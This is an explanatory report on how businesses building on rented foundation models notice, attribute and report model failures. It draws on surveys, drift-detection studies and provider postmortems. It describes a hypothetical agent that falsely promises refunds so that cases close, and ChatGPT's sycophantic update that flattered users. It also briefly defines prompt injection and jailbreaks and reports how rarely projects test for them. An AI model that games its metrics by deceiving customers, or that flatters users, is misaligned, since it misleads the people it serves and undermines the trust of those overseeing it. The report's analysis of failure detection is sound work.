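# Whether downstream deployers of foundation models can still recognize and report model failures

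## Who builds on foundation models, and what noticing a failure takes

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on very broad data that serves as the base for many different products. One such model may draft contracts for a law firm, summarise notes in a clinic and answer a web shop's customers. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) traces the supply chain from the data, computing hardware, energy, labour and code used to build a model, through the model itself, to the distribution channel that carries it to the applications that depend on it. The model provider is the organisation that trains the model and offers it to others. A downstream deployer is a person or organisation that builds or runs a product on a foundation model it did not train. When the model fails inside a product, the deployer and its customers encounter the failure, but the provider controls changes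 to the model. It therefore matters whether deployers can still recognise a failure and whether their reports reach someone who can act.

Deployers mostly reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a product send requests to a model that another company runs and receive its answers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a stakeholder analysis of AI supply chains, describes restricted APIs and exclusive partnerships as the typical ways to access a proprietary model. The alternative is an open model, whose files anyone may download and run, but few teams rely on open models alone. In a survey of 1,048 people who build with AI, reported by Yaron (2026) in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, 94% use closed models, 45% use open ones, and more than nine in ten users of open models also use closed ones.

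### A bicycle shop rents a model

A hypothetical online shop that sells bicycle parts wants an AI agent to answer its customers, so its four programmers rent a model. When a customer writes that the brake pads do not fit and asks to return them, the shop's software sends a request over the API to the model's provider. The request contains standing instructions about tone and limits, the relevant page of the returns policy, the customer's order record and the message itself. The provider's computers run the model and send back either text or a call to a function the programmers wrote, such as one that issues a refund. The shop's software carries out any call and shows the customer the reply.

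The programmers can rewrite the instructions, correct the policy page, cap the refunds or rent a different model, but they cannot inspect the model's training data or parameters. They learn of a fault there only through the model's outputs.

Writers do not agree on what to call such a firm. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that "downstream developer" has no generally accepted definition, and uses the term only for those who modify someone else's model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of their own). The bicycle shop does not modify the model, so it would not count. "Downstream deployer" covers the shop, though the EU's AI Act gives "deployer" its own legal meaning.

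### What training teaches, and what renting still demands

Suppose the shop had trained a model itself, say a small one that sorts incoming messages into returns, complaints and questions about fit. The programmers would have collected old messages, cleaned them, labelled them by hand, trained the model and tested it on messages they had held back. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of lifecycle, based on the experience of teams at Microsoft, from data collection to monitoring after release. By the end, the programmers would know some useful things almost by accident, such as that the old messages contained hardly any Dutch and that the model confuses complaints with returns about one time in twelve.

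A rented model's data and early tests belong to the provider, so the only data the shop needs to know about is its own documents and its customers' messages. But the shop still has to make its own test, because the provider has never tested the model on brake pads. It has good material for one. A developer whom Gao and colleagues interviewed used transcripts of past customer-support conversations to check a model for hallucination, the production of fluent statements with no basis in fact. The most common evaluation method among Yaron's respondents was less formal. It was "vibe review", in which people read some outputs and judge by feel.

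A programmer who judges the agent by feel can easily miss uncommon failures. If the agent gives a wrong answer in 1 conversation out of 100, a programmer who reads 50 conversations at random has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 conversations, assuming the programmer recognises a wrong answer on sight.

Recognising a failure takes knowledge of the product's domain, and the deployer usually has more of it than the provider. An engineer at the provider would have no reason to object to "you have 60 days to return the pads", but anyone who packs parcels at the shop knows that the limit is 30 days. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in fine-tuning, where the provider supplies the base model and computing infrastructure and the downstream firm brings specialised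 data and expertise. Its example is legal assistants from firms such as Harvey and Thomson Reuters. Within a deployer, though, the person who built the product is often not the person with the domain knowledge. One developer interviewed by Gao and colleagues said of sensitive customer data, "I'm not an expert in that field", and left the decision to the legal or compliance team.

### How many build this way, and who they are

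Model providers publish figures on how many developers and customers they have, though none counts deployers separately. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that more than 9 million developers build with Google's models each month. That figure covers "our APIs and key developer products", so it may well include people who use a Google tool to write code but never put a model into a product. OpenAI (2025) said 4 million developers had built with its technology. OpenAI's *One in a million* (2025) reports more than one million customers, including both companies with products on the API and companies whose staff use ChatGPT for office work. Adding these figures together would count many developers twice, since 87% of Yaron's respondents use more than one model. We can safely infer from the figures that there are millions of developers, but they don't show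 how many products those developers run or how many of those products have customers.

Yaron reported that 23% of the survey's respondents were founders or chief technology officers and 19% were "AI engineers", while only 2% were data scientists and 1% machine-learning engineers, the job titles closest to training models. Yaron also reported that about 68% worked in organisations of fewer than 100 people. *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), the write-up by Amplify Partners, the investment firm that ran the survey, adds that 51% of those with ten or more years in software had three years or fewer in AI. Seventeen percent of respondents said that non-developers regularly ship full-size features to customers. Most had no fine-tuning in their products, and most change a model's behaviour by editing its instructions, so the bicycle shop is typical in these respects.

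Yaron's respondents chose to take part, and Yaron presents the results as describing only them, not the industry. Gao and colleagues surveyed 86 practitioners who reuse pre-trained models and found that 47% had one or two years of experience with deep learning, the technique behind foundation models. But the survey excluded anyone with no such experience, so it can't show how many deployers have none. Many deployers may never have learned to evaluate a model, and if so, only some of them can have lost the skill.

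### Malfunction, misuse, misalignment

"Model failure" here covers three different troubles, and the shop's agent can supply an example of each.

A model malfunctions when it plainly fails to work correctly, as when the agent tells a customer that the return period is 60 days although the policy page it was given lists 30. Misuse occurs when a person uses a model for a harmful or prohibited purpose. Someone might use the bicycle shop's chat window to get the agent to write messages that impersonate a parcel service and ask for card numbers. The model may be doing exactly what its user wants, so a check for wrong answers would miss the misuse. A model is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. For example, the shop asks the agent to settle complaints and counts the closed cases. The agent starts telling customers that a refund is on its way, without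 issuing one, because customers who hear this stop writing and the case closes.

A single false sentence about a refund could come from a malfunction or from misalignment. To tell which, a deployer needs a series of cases, and usually some idea of what the model gains from the error.

Some failures are also easier to notice than others. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 705 failures of large language models (foundation models that produce text), which users of three open model families reported on the developer site GitHub. It counts quiet anomalies, such as incoherent or endlessly repetitive text, as failures alongside crashes and error codes. Crashes made up 61.1% of the failures, frozen processes 2.7% and incorrect functionality 33.9%. These users ran the models on their own machines, where an incompatible software library or a full memory stops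 everything. A firm that rents a model over an API leaves most of the software and hardware to the provider, so quiet failures probably make up a larger share of the ones it sees, though Yu and colleagues did not measure this. Their collection also includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so a silent failure, one that triggers no error message, failed test or other outward warning, was unlikely to be included.

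### Hits and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a checker, human or automated, separates failures from sound work. The detection rate is the share of failures it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound work it flags.

Suppose an employee of the shop reads 200 conversations, 20 of which contain a failure. She flags 12 of those 20, a detection rate of 60%, and 9 of the other 180, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Both rates are needed to judge how well she recognizes failures, because an employee who flagged all 200 conversations would have a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

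Her flags also become less useful as failures become rarer. In the 200 conversations, 12 of her 21 flags were right. If she worked equally well on 1,000 conversations with only 10 failures, she would catch 6 of them and wrongly flag about 50 sound conversations, so only about one flag in nine would be right. Whoever receives those flags may soon stop reading them carefully.

### Five steps from a failure to a report

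A failure has to pass five steps before anyone can act on it. Even a perfect checker has to see the failure first and then report it. The table shows these steps for the agent's false promise of a 60-day return period. The numbers are invented, and each probability applies only to failures that passed the previous step.

| Step | In the bicycle shop | Invented chance | Left of 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
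| It leaves a visible trace | The conversation stays in a log that staff can open | 0.8 | 800 |
| Someone looks | An employee reads that conversation | 0.5 | 400 |
| That person recognises it | She knows the limit is 30 days and sees the error | 0.6 | 240 |
| She attributes it to the model | She rules out the policy page and the shop's own code | 0.7 | 168 |
| She reports it to someone who can act | Word reaches a colleague who can restrict the agent, or the provider | 0.5 | 84 |

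The product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.084, so about one failure in twelve gets through all five steps, even though no single step in the table has a rate below 0.5.

The third step is the employee's detection rate on the conversations she reads, which training courses and checking tools most obviously improve. If a very good course raised it from 0.6 to 0.9, the result would rise to 0.126, about one failure in eight. Perfect recognition would bring it only to 0.14. Raising any of the five chances by half raises the result by half, so the steps differ only in how much room they have to improve. The trace, at 0.8, can improve by at most a quarter, while looking and reporting, at 0.5 each, could both double.

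People outside software may find working out what caused a failure the least obvious step. When the agent promises 60 days, the model may have ignored the policy page, but the shop's search function may equally have fetched last year's page, or a programmer may have left an old sentence in the instructions. More than one company may also be behind the API. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) notes that a model's creator and its host can be separate organisations, and that an outsider may be unable to tell whether a "model" is one trained system or several parts, some of them ordinary hand-written code. Among the self-hosted failures that Yu and colleagues traced to a cause, 45.7% came from the software and hardware environment and 25.4% from the user's own configuration, so a user who blamed the model every time would usually have been wrong.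 Those proportions may differ for a rented model, where the provider largely manages the environment, but the shop's own documents and settings are still possible causes.

The table would be hard to fill with real numbers, because the steps affect one another. If the shop reads a conversation only after a customer complains, the employee sees mostly glaring failures and recognises a good share of them. If the shop also reads random conversations, she sees more failures, but the average one is harder to spot. The second chance, that someone reads the failure, then goes up, and the third, that the reader recognises it, goes down. A detection rate from an experiment in which participants know they are looking for errors also won't apply unchanged to an employee skimming logs.

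Repetition makes a report more likely, up to a point. If the agent makes the same false promise in 20 conversations, and each has an independent 0.084 chance of leading to a report, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.916²⁰, or about 83%. But the conversations are not independent, because they all pass through the same log, employee and reporting channel. If the shop keeps no log, none of the 20 gets past the first step.

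## What a model's API shows and hides

When the bicycle shop's agent promises a 60-day return period, the shop can store the request its software sent and the response the API returned. The computation that produced the "60" stays on the provider's machines, so any evidence the shop has of the failure must be in those two messages.

### What comes back with an answer

Along with the model's text or function call, a response usually includes the name of the model version, the reason the model stopped writing (for example, it finished or hit a length limit) and usage data, mainly the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the request and the answer. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and several providers return a summary of it instead of the full text. Some APIs also return log probabilities, which record how likely each candidate for the next token was.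 A provider serves each model at an address called an endpoint. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found log probabilities at 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers.

Every response also carries a status code. The code 200 means that the server accepted the request and completed a reply. The server would send a 200 whether the answer was "60 days" or "30 days", because nothing between the model and the shop checks the answer against the returns policy. Other codes indicate problems such as a malformed request or an overloaded server, and software can count these codes automatically. At 17:23 UTC on June 16, 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to return errors. Anthropic posted a public notice, *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), six minutes later, and the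 errors ended within two hours.

A notice about bad answers can be much less useful. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI posted *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which listed three affected API services. Eight minutes later, OpenAI had still described the problem only as "a potential issue" that it was investigating. A deployer who read the notice would have known to check its logs, but not what to look for.

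### What the provider keeps

A deployer without the model's weights (its parameters) cannot compare today's model with last month's, or search it for a behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers. The deployer can find such a behaviour only if someone happens to type the phrase.

Hidden training data makes a model's weak spots hard to predict. The shop's programmers cannot look up how much Dutch text a rented model was trained on. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5's training data as publicly available information, information from third parties, and information that users or human trainers provide or generate. The shop would have to test the agent in Dutch to find out how well it works in that language.

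Without the full reasoning, a deployer mostly loses evidence of the model's motives. If a shop's agent promises refunds only to get cases closed, the full reasoning might show that motive, while a two-line summary might read "reassured the customer about the refund". The shop would then have trouble telling misalignment from an ordinary mistake.

The shop also cannot see what goes wrong for the provider's other customers. If a failure occurs in 1 conversation out of 10,000 and the shop has 1,000 conversations a month, it will see the failure about once every ten months and may well dismiss it as a fluke. Across 5,000 similar shops, the failure would occur about 500 times a month. Only the provider can see the pattern, and only if the shops report their cases or the provider's staff can read the conversations.

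Public documentation could close some of these gaps, but providers publish less than they might. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages aren't fully comparable because the 2025 index revised the indicators and added companies, but some companies did stop disclosing facts they had published before. The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use the models and the effects of that use. Deployers might have learned of other customers' failures from disclosures about the last two.

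On the index, which scores public disclosure, IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Google and OpenAI, which have millions of developers each, were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Firms that sell mainly to businesses scored considerably higher than the rest. A large customer may learn more under contract, but a company with four programmers probably won't.

Test results are easier to find than facts about training data, but hard to apply to a particular product. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions may score well on them but do worse on questions about a particular product, such as brake pads.

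### The same code, a different model

The system behind the API can change even if the shop's programmers leave their code untouched for months. Providers typically offer fixed version names, which suggest that a given name always refers to the same model, but customers have no practical way to check. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) lists changes a provider might make. It might train the model further, store its parameters at lower numerical precision to save money (quantisation), or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Different chips, a new compiler or a routing error can also change the output. xAI's model Grok ran with an altered system prompt on the social network X on three occasions in 2025. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

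Providers have not always recognised how many of these routes exist. In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse. In a reply quoted by Willison (2024), Jason D. Clinton of Anthropic said that every server loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software, and wrote, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen." Clinton may have been right about Claude 3, since users also complain when nothing has changed. But a model's answers can change even when its file stays the same, as happened on Anthropic's own servers sixteen months later.

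In the best-known early attempt to measure drift, published in July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported that its accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had detected a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of mathematical ability. The study had also counted code as failing when formatting marks around it stopped it from running directly. Still, the model's behaviour had changed, and a product that passed GPT-4's code straight to another program could have broken.

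Newer methods test only whether a model has changed, without measuring its quality. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", request one token of output and record the log probabilities. These values vary even when the model hasn't changed, partly because the server processes other customers' requests in the same batch. The researchers therefore average several samples from each of two periods and check whether the difference between the averages exceeds the differences they get when they randomly shuffle the samples between the periods. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling for a year costs $0.14, compared with $332 for repeating a set of algebra questions.

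The test ran hourly for more than four months on 189 endpoints from 10 providers. It detected 9 likely changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks, a company that hosts models, or 2.2 per endpoint per year. Nebius had 7 across 36 endpoints (0.9 per endpoint per year), and Microsoft's Azure had 2 across 4 (1.3). At these rates, a deployer using one of these hosts can expect about one or two changes per endpoint each year. The figures don't show whether the answers got better or worse, and they cover only endpoints that return log probabilities, which most endpoints don't.

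For the remaining endpoints, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. A model gives each candidate token a score, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If two tokens have scores z₁ and z₂, the odds of the first over the second at temperature τ are e^((z₁ − z₂)/τ) to 1. With equal scores, each token appears half the time. If a change to the model then makes the scores differ by 0.01, the odds at a temperature of 0.001 become e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, and the model almost always returns the same token. If the scores had already differed by 1, an extra 0.01 would have made no visible difference. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers and found suitable prompts easily on most of them.

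### Seven changes that made answers worse

Providers sometimes explain a drop in quality afterward. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and two accounts by Anthropic, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which covers spring 2026.

| Change | Start | Correction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
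| Sycophantic GPT-4o update in ChatGPT | April 24, 2025 | April 29, 2025 | 5 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4, 2025 | 30 days; last rollout on September 18 |
| Stray characters in Claude's output | August 25, 2025 | September 2, 2025 | 8 days |
| Compiler fault in Claude's choice of tokens | August 25, 2025 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5) and 12 (Opus 3), 2025 | 10 and 18 days |
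| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 34 days |
| Loss of earlier reasoning in Claude Code | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 days |
| Instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 4 days |

The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy then, and it released the update because of the positive results, without announcing it in advance. After two days of watching usage and feedback, the company changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday.

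In this case, the informal testing sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks" were a better warning than the quantitative results. This supports the "vibe review" that Yaron's respondents favour, at least for faults that affect the tone of many answers. Customer ratings seem less reliable. OpenAI had begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in training, and believes this probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The bicycle shop could make the same mistake if it judged its agent by ratings, because customers who are wrongly told that the pads will fit are happy with the answer until the parcel arrives. OpenAI discusses only ChatGPT and does not say whether any deployer's product changed.

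The Claude faults of 2025 reached deployers through the Claude API, which Anthropic's status record, *Model output quality* (2025), lists among the affected services. The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29 a routine load-balancing change misrouted many more requests, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. Users complained of worse answers, and some saw errors in code or Thai or Chinese characters in English replies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problems initially looked like normal variation.

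Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback, according to passages that Willison (2025) reproduces. The reports it received seemed to contradict one another because each fault had its own symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic later thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults.

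A deployer would have had trouble finding the routing fault alone. In mid-August, when the fault affected about 0.8% of requests, a random sample of 50 would have had a 33% chance (1 − 0.992⁵⁰) of including at least one sent to a wrong server, and that request might still have produced a good answer. Comparing results with other deployers might also have been misleading. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which also sells access to Claude, the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, about a ninetieth of the overall peak. Two deployers using the same model through different services could therefore have honestly disagreed about whether it had got worse.

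The stray characters were easier to detect, because any reader can see that Thai does not belong in an English reply and a few lines of code can search for it. Anthropic has since added such a test to its own release process.

The faults of spring 2026 were in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and in related products, including a kit that other firms use to build agents. The API was unaffected. Anthropic was in roughly the position of a deployer, since the mistakes were in the software and instructions around a model. Even with the advantage of having trained the model, Anthropic did not at first reproduce the problems in its internal use and evaluations.

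The fault that discarded earlier reasoning got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. There was a clue in the usage data, since the fault probably also made users' allowances run out faster than expected, which some users had reported separately. The instruction to write briefly passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, but only after Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time.

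Fortune (2026) reported on April 14, nine days before Anthropic's explanation, that users were angry about the decline and about what they saw as a lack of transparency. Anthropic had announced the lower reasoning effort inside the product, and most users kept the new default. But InfoQ (2026) reports that Reddit users found Claude Code passed tasks to a cheaper model more often than they expected, and that only its detailed logs showed this.

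The table can't show how long a typical fault lasts, because its accounts come from only two companies, and companies choose which failures to explain. It also leaves out faults that nobody noticed.

### Which layer failed?

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot much like the shop's. The model's supplier, its host, the developer and the user each control different parts of the system, and each can generally see only their own. Even when the model is open, the software around it may still be closed to inspection.

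The parts also affect one another. *Caught in the Cascade*, an earlier position paper by Neumann and Singh, describes a hypothetical mental-health chatbot whose user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The memory function adds the user's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, the therapeutic guidelines trigger a workplace-counselling procedure, and the safety filter escalates the case as possible burnout. Testing the model alone would show that it recognises distress, and testing the finished product would show its final response, but neither test would show how a passing remark became a high-priority case. The example is an illustration, and the paper does not measure how often such chains occur.

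The bicycle shop could have the same problem. Suppose its search function retrieves both the current policy, with its 30-day limit, and an expired Christmas offer that allowed 60 days. The shop has instructed the agent to interpret the rules in the customer's favour, so the agent promises 60 days. Deleting the old offer or changing the instruction would fix the problem. A more reliable model might also have ruled out the offer based on its date. The programmers will probably fix whichever weakness they find first and leave the others in place.

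Deployers could search more systematically by switching layers on and off, as Anthropic did with the lines of its prompt. If they have three layers of their own (instructions, search and a filter), there are 2³ = 8 combinations to test. If the error recurs in only 1 out of 100 replays, they need about 300 replays of each combination to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or about 2,400 in total. The provider's own instructions, filters and servers stay on throughout.

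Replaying a request is also a sound test only if nothing has changed on the provider's side. During the compiler fault of 2025, a prompt could fail in one request and work in the next, and a later replay might have run on repaired servers. A programmer who rewrote the agent's instructions on September 3, 2025, and saw better answers on September 5 could easily have credited the rewrite, even if the provider's repair was the cause.

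## What developers check for, and the misuse they overlook

A deployer that stores every request and response still has to decide what to look for in them. Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 developers and surveyed 86 who build on other people's models, asking what they worry about, what they do about it and what gets in their way. They then went through all 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems, to see which of the developers' worries each case matched.

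### Worries and incidents

Survey respondents rated eight concerns from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (extremely important). The table shows each concern's average rating beside the incidents that matched it.

| Concern | Average rating | Incidents | Share of 874 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 4.56 | 66 | 7.6% |
| Data leaks and privacy breaches | 4.55 | 18 | 2.1% |
| Pre-training data | 4.52 | 4 | 0.5% |
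| Data management | 4.35 | 27 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 242 | 27.7% |
| Reliability | 4.27 | 440 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 283 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 270 | 30.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one incident can fall into several categories.

Respondents didn't dismiss any of the concerns. All the ratings lie within 0.35 points of one another, and 81% of respondents rated even the lowest-ranked concern, unintended use, very or extremely important. The incidents are spread much less evenly across the concerns. Half are reliability failures, such as a self-driving car running a red light, while four involve pre-training data, the third-highest concern.

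Developers may still be right to worry about data. The database depends on what outsiders notice, and a person whose medical record ended up in a training set will probably never find out. The counts also can't show how often an ordinary product fails, and Gao and colleagues did not link the developers they questioned to any of the incidents. The mismatch over unintended use is harder to explain by these limits. Outsiders noticed unintended use in almost a third of the incidents, yet respondents rated it last and only 6 of the 18 interviewees mentioned it.

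Unintended use is a wider category than misuse. It includes probing a model with unsafe questions, but also using a product outside its purpose or relying on it too much. A customer of the bicycle shop might ask the returns agent whether worn brake pads will last one more ride down a mountain. The customer means no harm, but a confident "yes" could lead to an injury, and a programmer who tests the agent only on returns would miss the problem.

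Gao and colleagues found both a reliability failure and unintended use in 15.1% of the incidents. If the two problems were unrelated, we would expect an overlap of about 15.5% (0.503 × 0.309). Both are common in the database, and the overlap gives no sign that one makes the other more likely. They nonetheless take it as evidence that people widely adopt unreliable software for purposes it was not made for.

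Two of the three highest-rated worries concern things that a firm renting a model can do little about, because it has no fine-tuning data and cannot inspect the pre-training data. It has much more control over how customers use the agent.

### What developers do about their worries

Respondents also scored eight safety practices from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task"). Collecting users' feedback about safety had the lowest average score, 2.86, and 12.8% of respondents said they didn't do it at all. Keeping clear documentation was second lowest at 2.93, and ensuring dataset quality was highest at 3.25.

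The questionnaire covered only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. Only seven of the 18 said they monitored their models' inputs and outputs, so this practice received no score, although it is probably the most direct way to discover misuse. One of the seven received a notification of every prompt and the model's output, which might work for a product with 30 conversations a day but would be impractical for one with 3,000.

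Developers also tested less often for misuse (a score of 2.94) than for bad behaviour by the model itself (3.22), a moderate difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Tests for malfunction are probably easier to write. The shop's programmers know the correct answer to a question about the return period, but to test for misuse they have to imagine what a dishonest customer would type.

Among the obstacles in the survey, poor documentation of models and datasets tied with a lack of staff for the highest score, 4.26 out of 5. About 86% of respondents agreed that unfamiliarity with safety terms and techniques was a difficulty. "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough," one interviewee said. Another complained that public benchmarks often had little to do with the project's field.

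Eight of the interviewees relied on the company behind a model to follow good safety practice. A team of four programmers has little choice but to trust the provider on training data. However, the provider doesn't know that the shop never asks for card numbers in its chat, so it can't check for such requests on the shop's behalf.

### Builders with and without training

The survey left out people with no experience of deep learning, so it provides little evidence about untrained builders. The interviews are limited in a similar way, because Gao and colleagues recruited most of their interviewees through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ten of the 18 listed a PhD as their degree. The study can't show whether a programmer who has only ever paid for access to a model would do less testing, or would know the customers better and spot more problems.

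Nobody seems to have published a survey in 2025 or 2026 that directly compares builders with and without machine-learning training, or an experiment that gives both groups the same faulty product and compares their detection and false-alarm rates.

The closest studies address other questions. In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave eight novice machine-learning engineers a faulty script and free use of ChatGPT. The novices sometimes led the model and sometimes followed it. The study included no experienced engineers for comparison, and finding a bug in machine-learning code is a different task from judging a third-party model's answers.

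Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, compared their system with a simpler tool in an experiment with 16 people. The system proposes borderline inputs for a product, asks the user to explain why a response is wrong and saves each case for later tests. Participants wrote more specific instructions and built larger test sets with the system. This suggests that a tool can help builders imagine difficult cases, though a larger test set doesn't guarantee a higher detection rate.

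### How teams judge their products

For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, including builders much like the shop's programmers. Most used a model through an API, and the group included designers and marketing staff as well as engineers. Twelve began with informal "vibe checks", 15 consulted experts in the product's field, and 13 tried automated tests, which none found as reliable as they wanted.

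Seventeen of the 19 collected feedback from users. The low score in the survey by Gao and colleagues was for feedback on safety specifically, so the two results may not conflict. The teams here often collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which several distrusted. One participant, who worked on legal research, pointed out that such a rating can't show which of several possible errors occurred. Ratings help even less against misuse, since a fraudster who gets a convincing scam message from the model has no reason to press thumbs-down.

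Users and developers may also disagree about whether anything went wrong. A participant who worked on voice interfaces for cars described tests in which the model did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff considered this a bug, but the user was delighted.

Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble using evaluation results to improve their products, often because they couldn't tell which part was at fault. One participant asked what the team would do if it scored 0.5 for groundedness, which measures how far answers rest on the supplied documents. The best answer was "we'll monitor for trends". Another described teams that learned of a fault late in development and launched anyway. In such cases someone has recognised the failure, but the team can't identify the cause or is unwilling to fix it. The participant who asked about groundedness also said that some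 teams launch without evaluating at all.

Teams that run agents also depend heavily on people to evaluate them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners with 86 systems in production or pilot use. Human evaluation was the most common method (74%), followed by a second model acting as judge (52%) and fixed rules (42%). Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods, so the percentages are rough. Human evaluation includes experts approving an agent's proposed actions before it carries them out.

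Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a prepared set of tasks with expected answers). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials of different versions on different users. Every team that used a model as judge also had people review the judge's work. Some teams sent experts the answers the judge had scored with low confidence, plus a random sample of those scored with high confidence, because mistakes in the high-confidence group would otherwise go unnoticed.

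The interviewed teams put correctness ahead of security, and often relied on restrictions such as read-only access to limit the damage. This approach is easier to defend for an internal tool, whose users the firm can identify and discipline, than for a public chatbot. Just over half of the surveyed systems mainly served a firm's own employees. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks, so the teams they studied may well be more careful than most.

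A deployer's own test can overturn a choice that looks obvious from general results. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes a rule-based test of ten models as public-service agents. The main risks were work left undone and documents that contradicted the official records. The institution that used the test chose one of the least productive models because none of that model's files contradicted the records or consisted of boilerplate. Before making that choice, the institution had to decide which outcomes counted as failures.

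That decision often needs someone from outside the programming team. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team that worked out its criteria with teaching experts. The team had trouble getting enough example conversations from the experts, so it added artificial data. It also combined the experts' views with developers' judgment and scores from a model.

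### Tests for hostile users

Tests of ordinary tasks may not show how a product responds to a user who wants it to do something harmful. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked for tests in 157 open-source agent projects. They found conventional software tests in 137 of them, and 95 had some test of security or safety, such as a check that an agent cannot open a forbidden website. Only 8 projects, or 5.1%, had tests specifically for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.

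In 45 of the projects, Dai and colleagues found a route by which untrusted material could influence an agent's later actions. Only 8 projects had tests for such attacks, so at least 37 of these 45 had none. The researchers saw only public files and may have missed private tests. They also did not confirm that an attack along any of these routes would succeed.

Some firms put serious work into such tests. Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners before building their system, and those with large business clients tested for abusive, sexual or brand-damaging output. Some clients had their own rules, such as never mentioning a competitor's products. Teams without the expertise sometimes hired outside specialists. People who work on public chatbots, for instance at banks, reported that users "try anything". Five interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a team's effort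 depends partly on what its clients would find embarrassing. A scam message written in polite, correct English might pass all of these tests.

Specialists also miss some risks. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or use datasets for red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They concluded that these practitioners, when defining risk, tend to overlook where people use a model, how the conversation develops and who the user is. A bicycle shop that used such a dataset would still have to add attacks relevant to its business, such as a false claim that a parcel never arrived.

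### The same misuse from two sides

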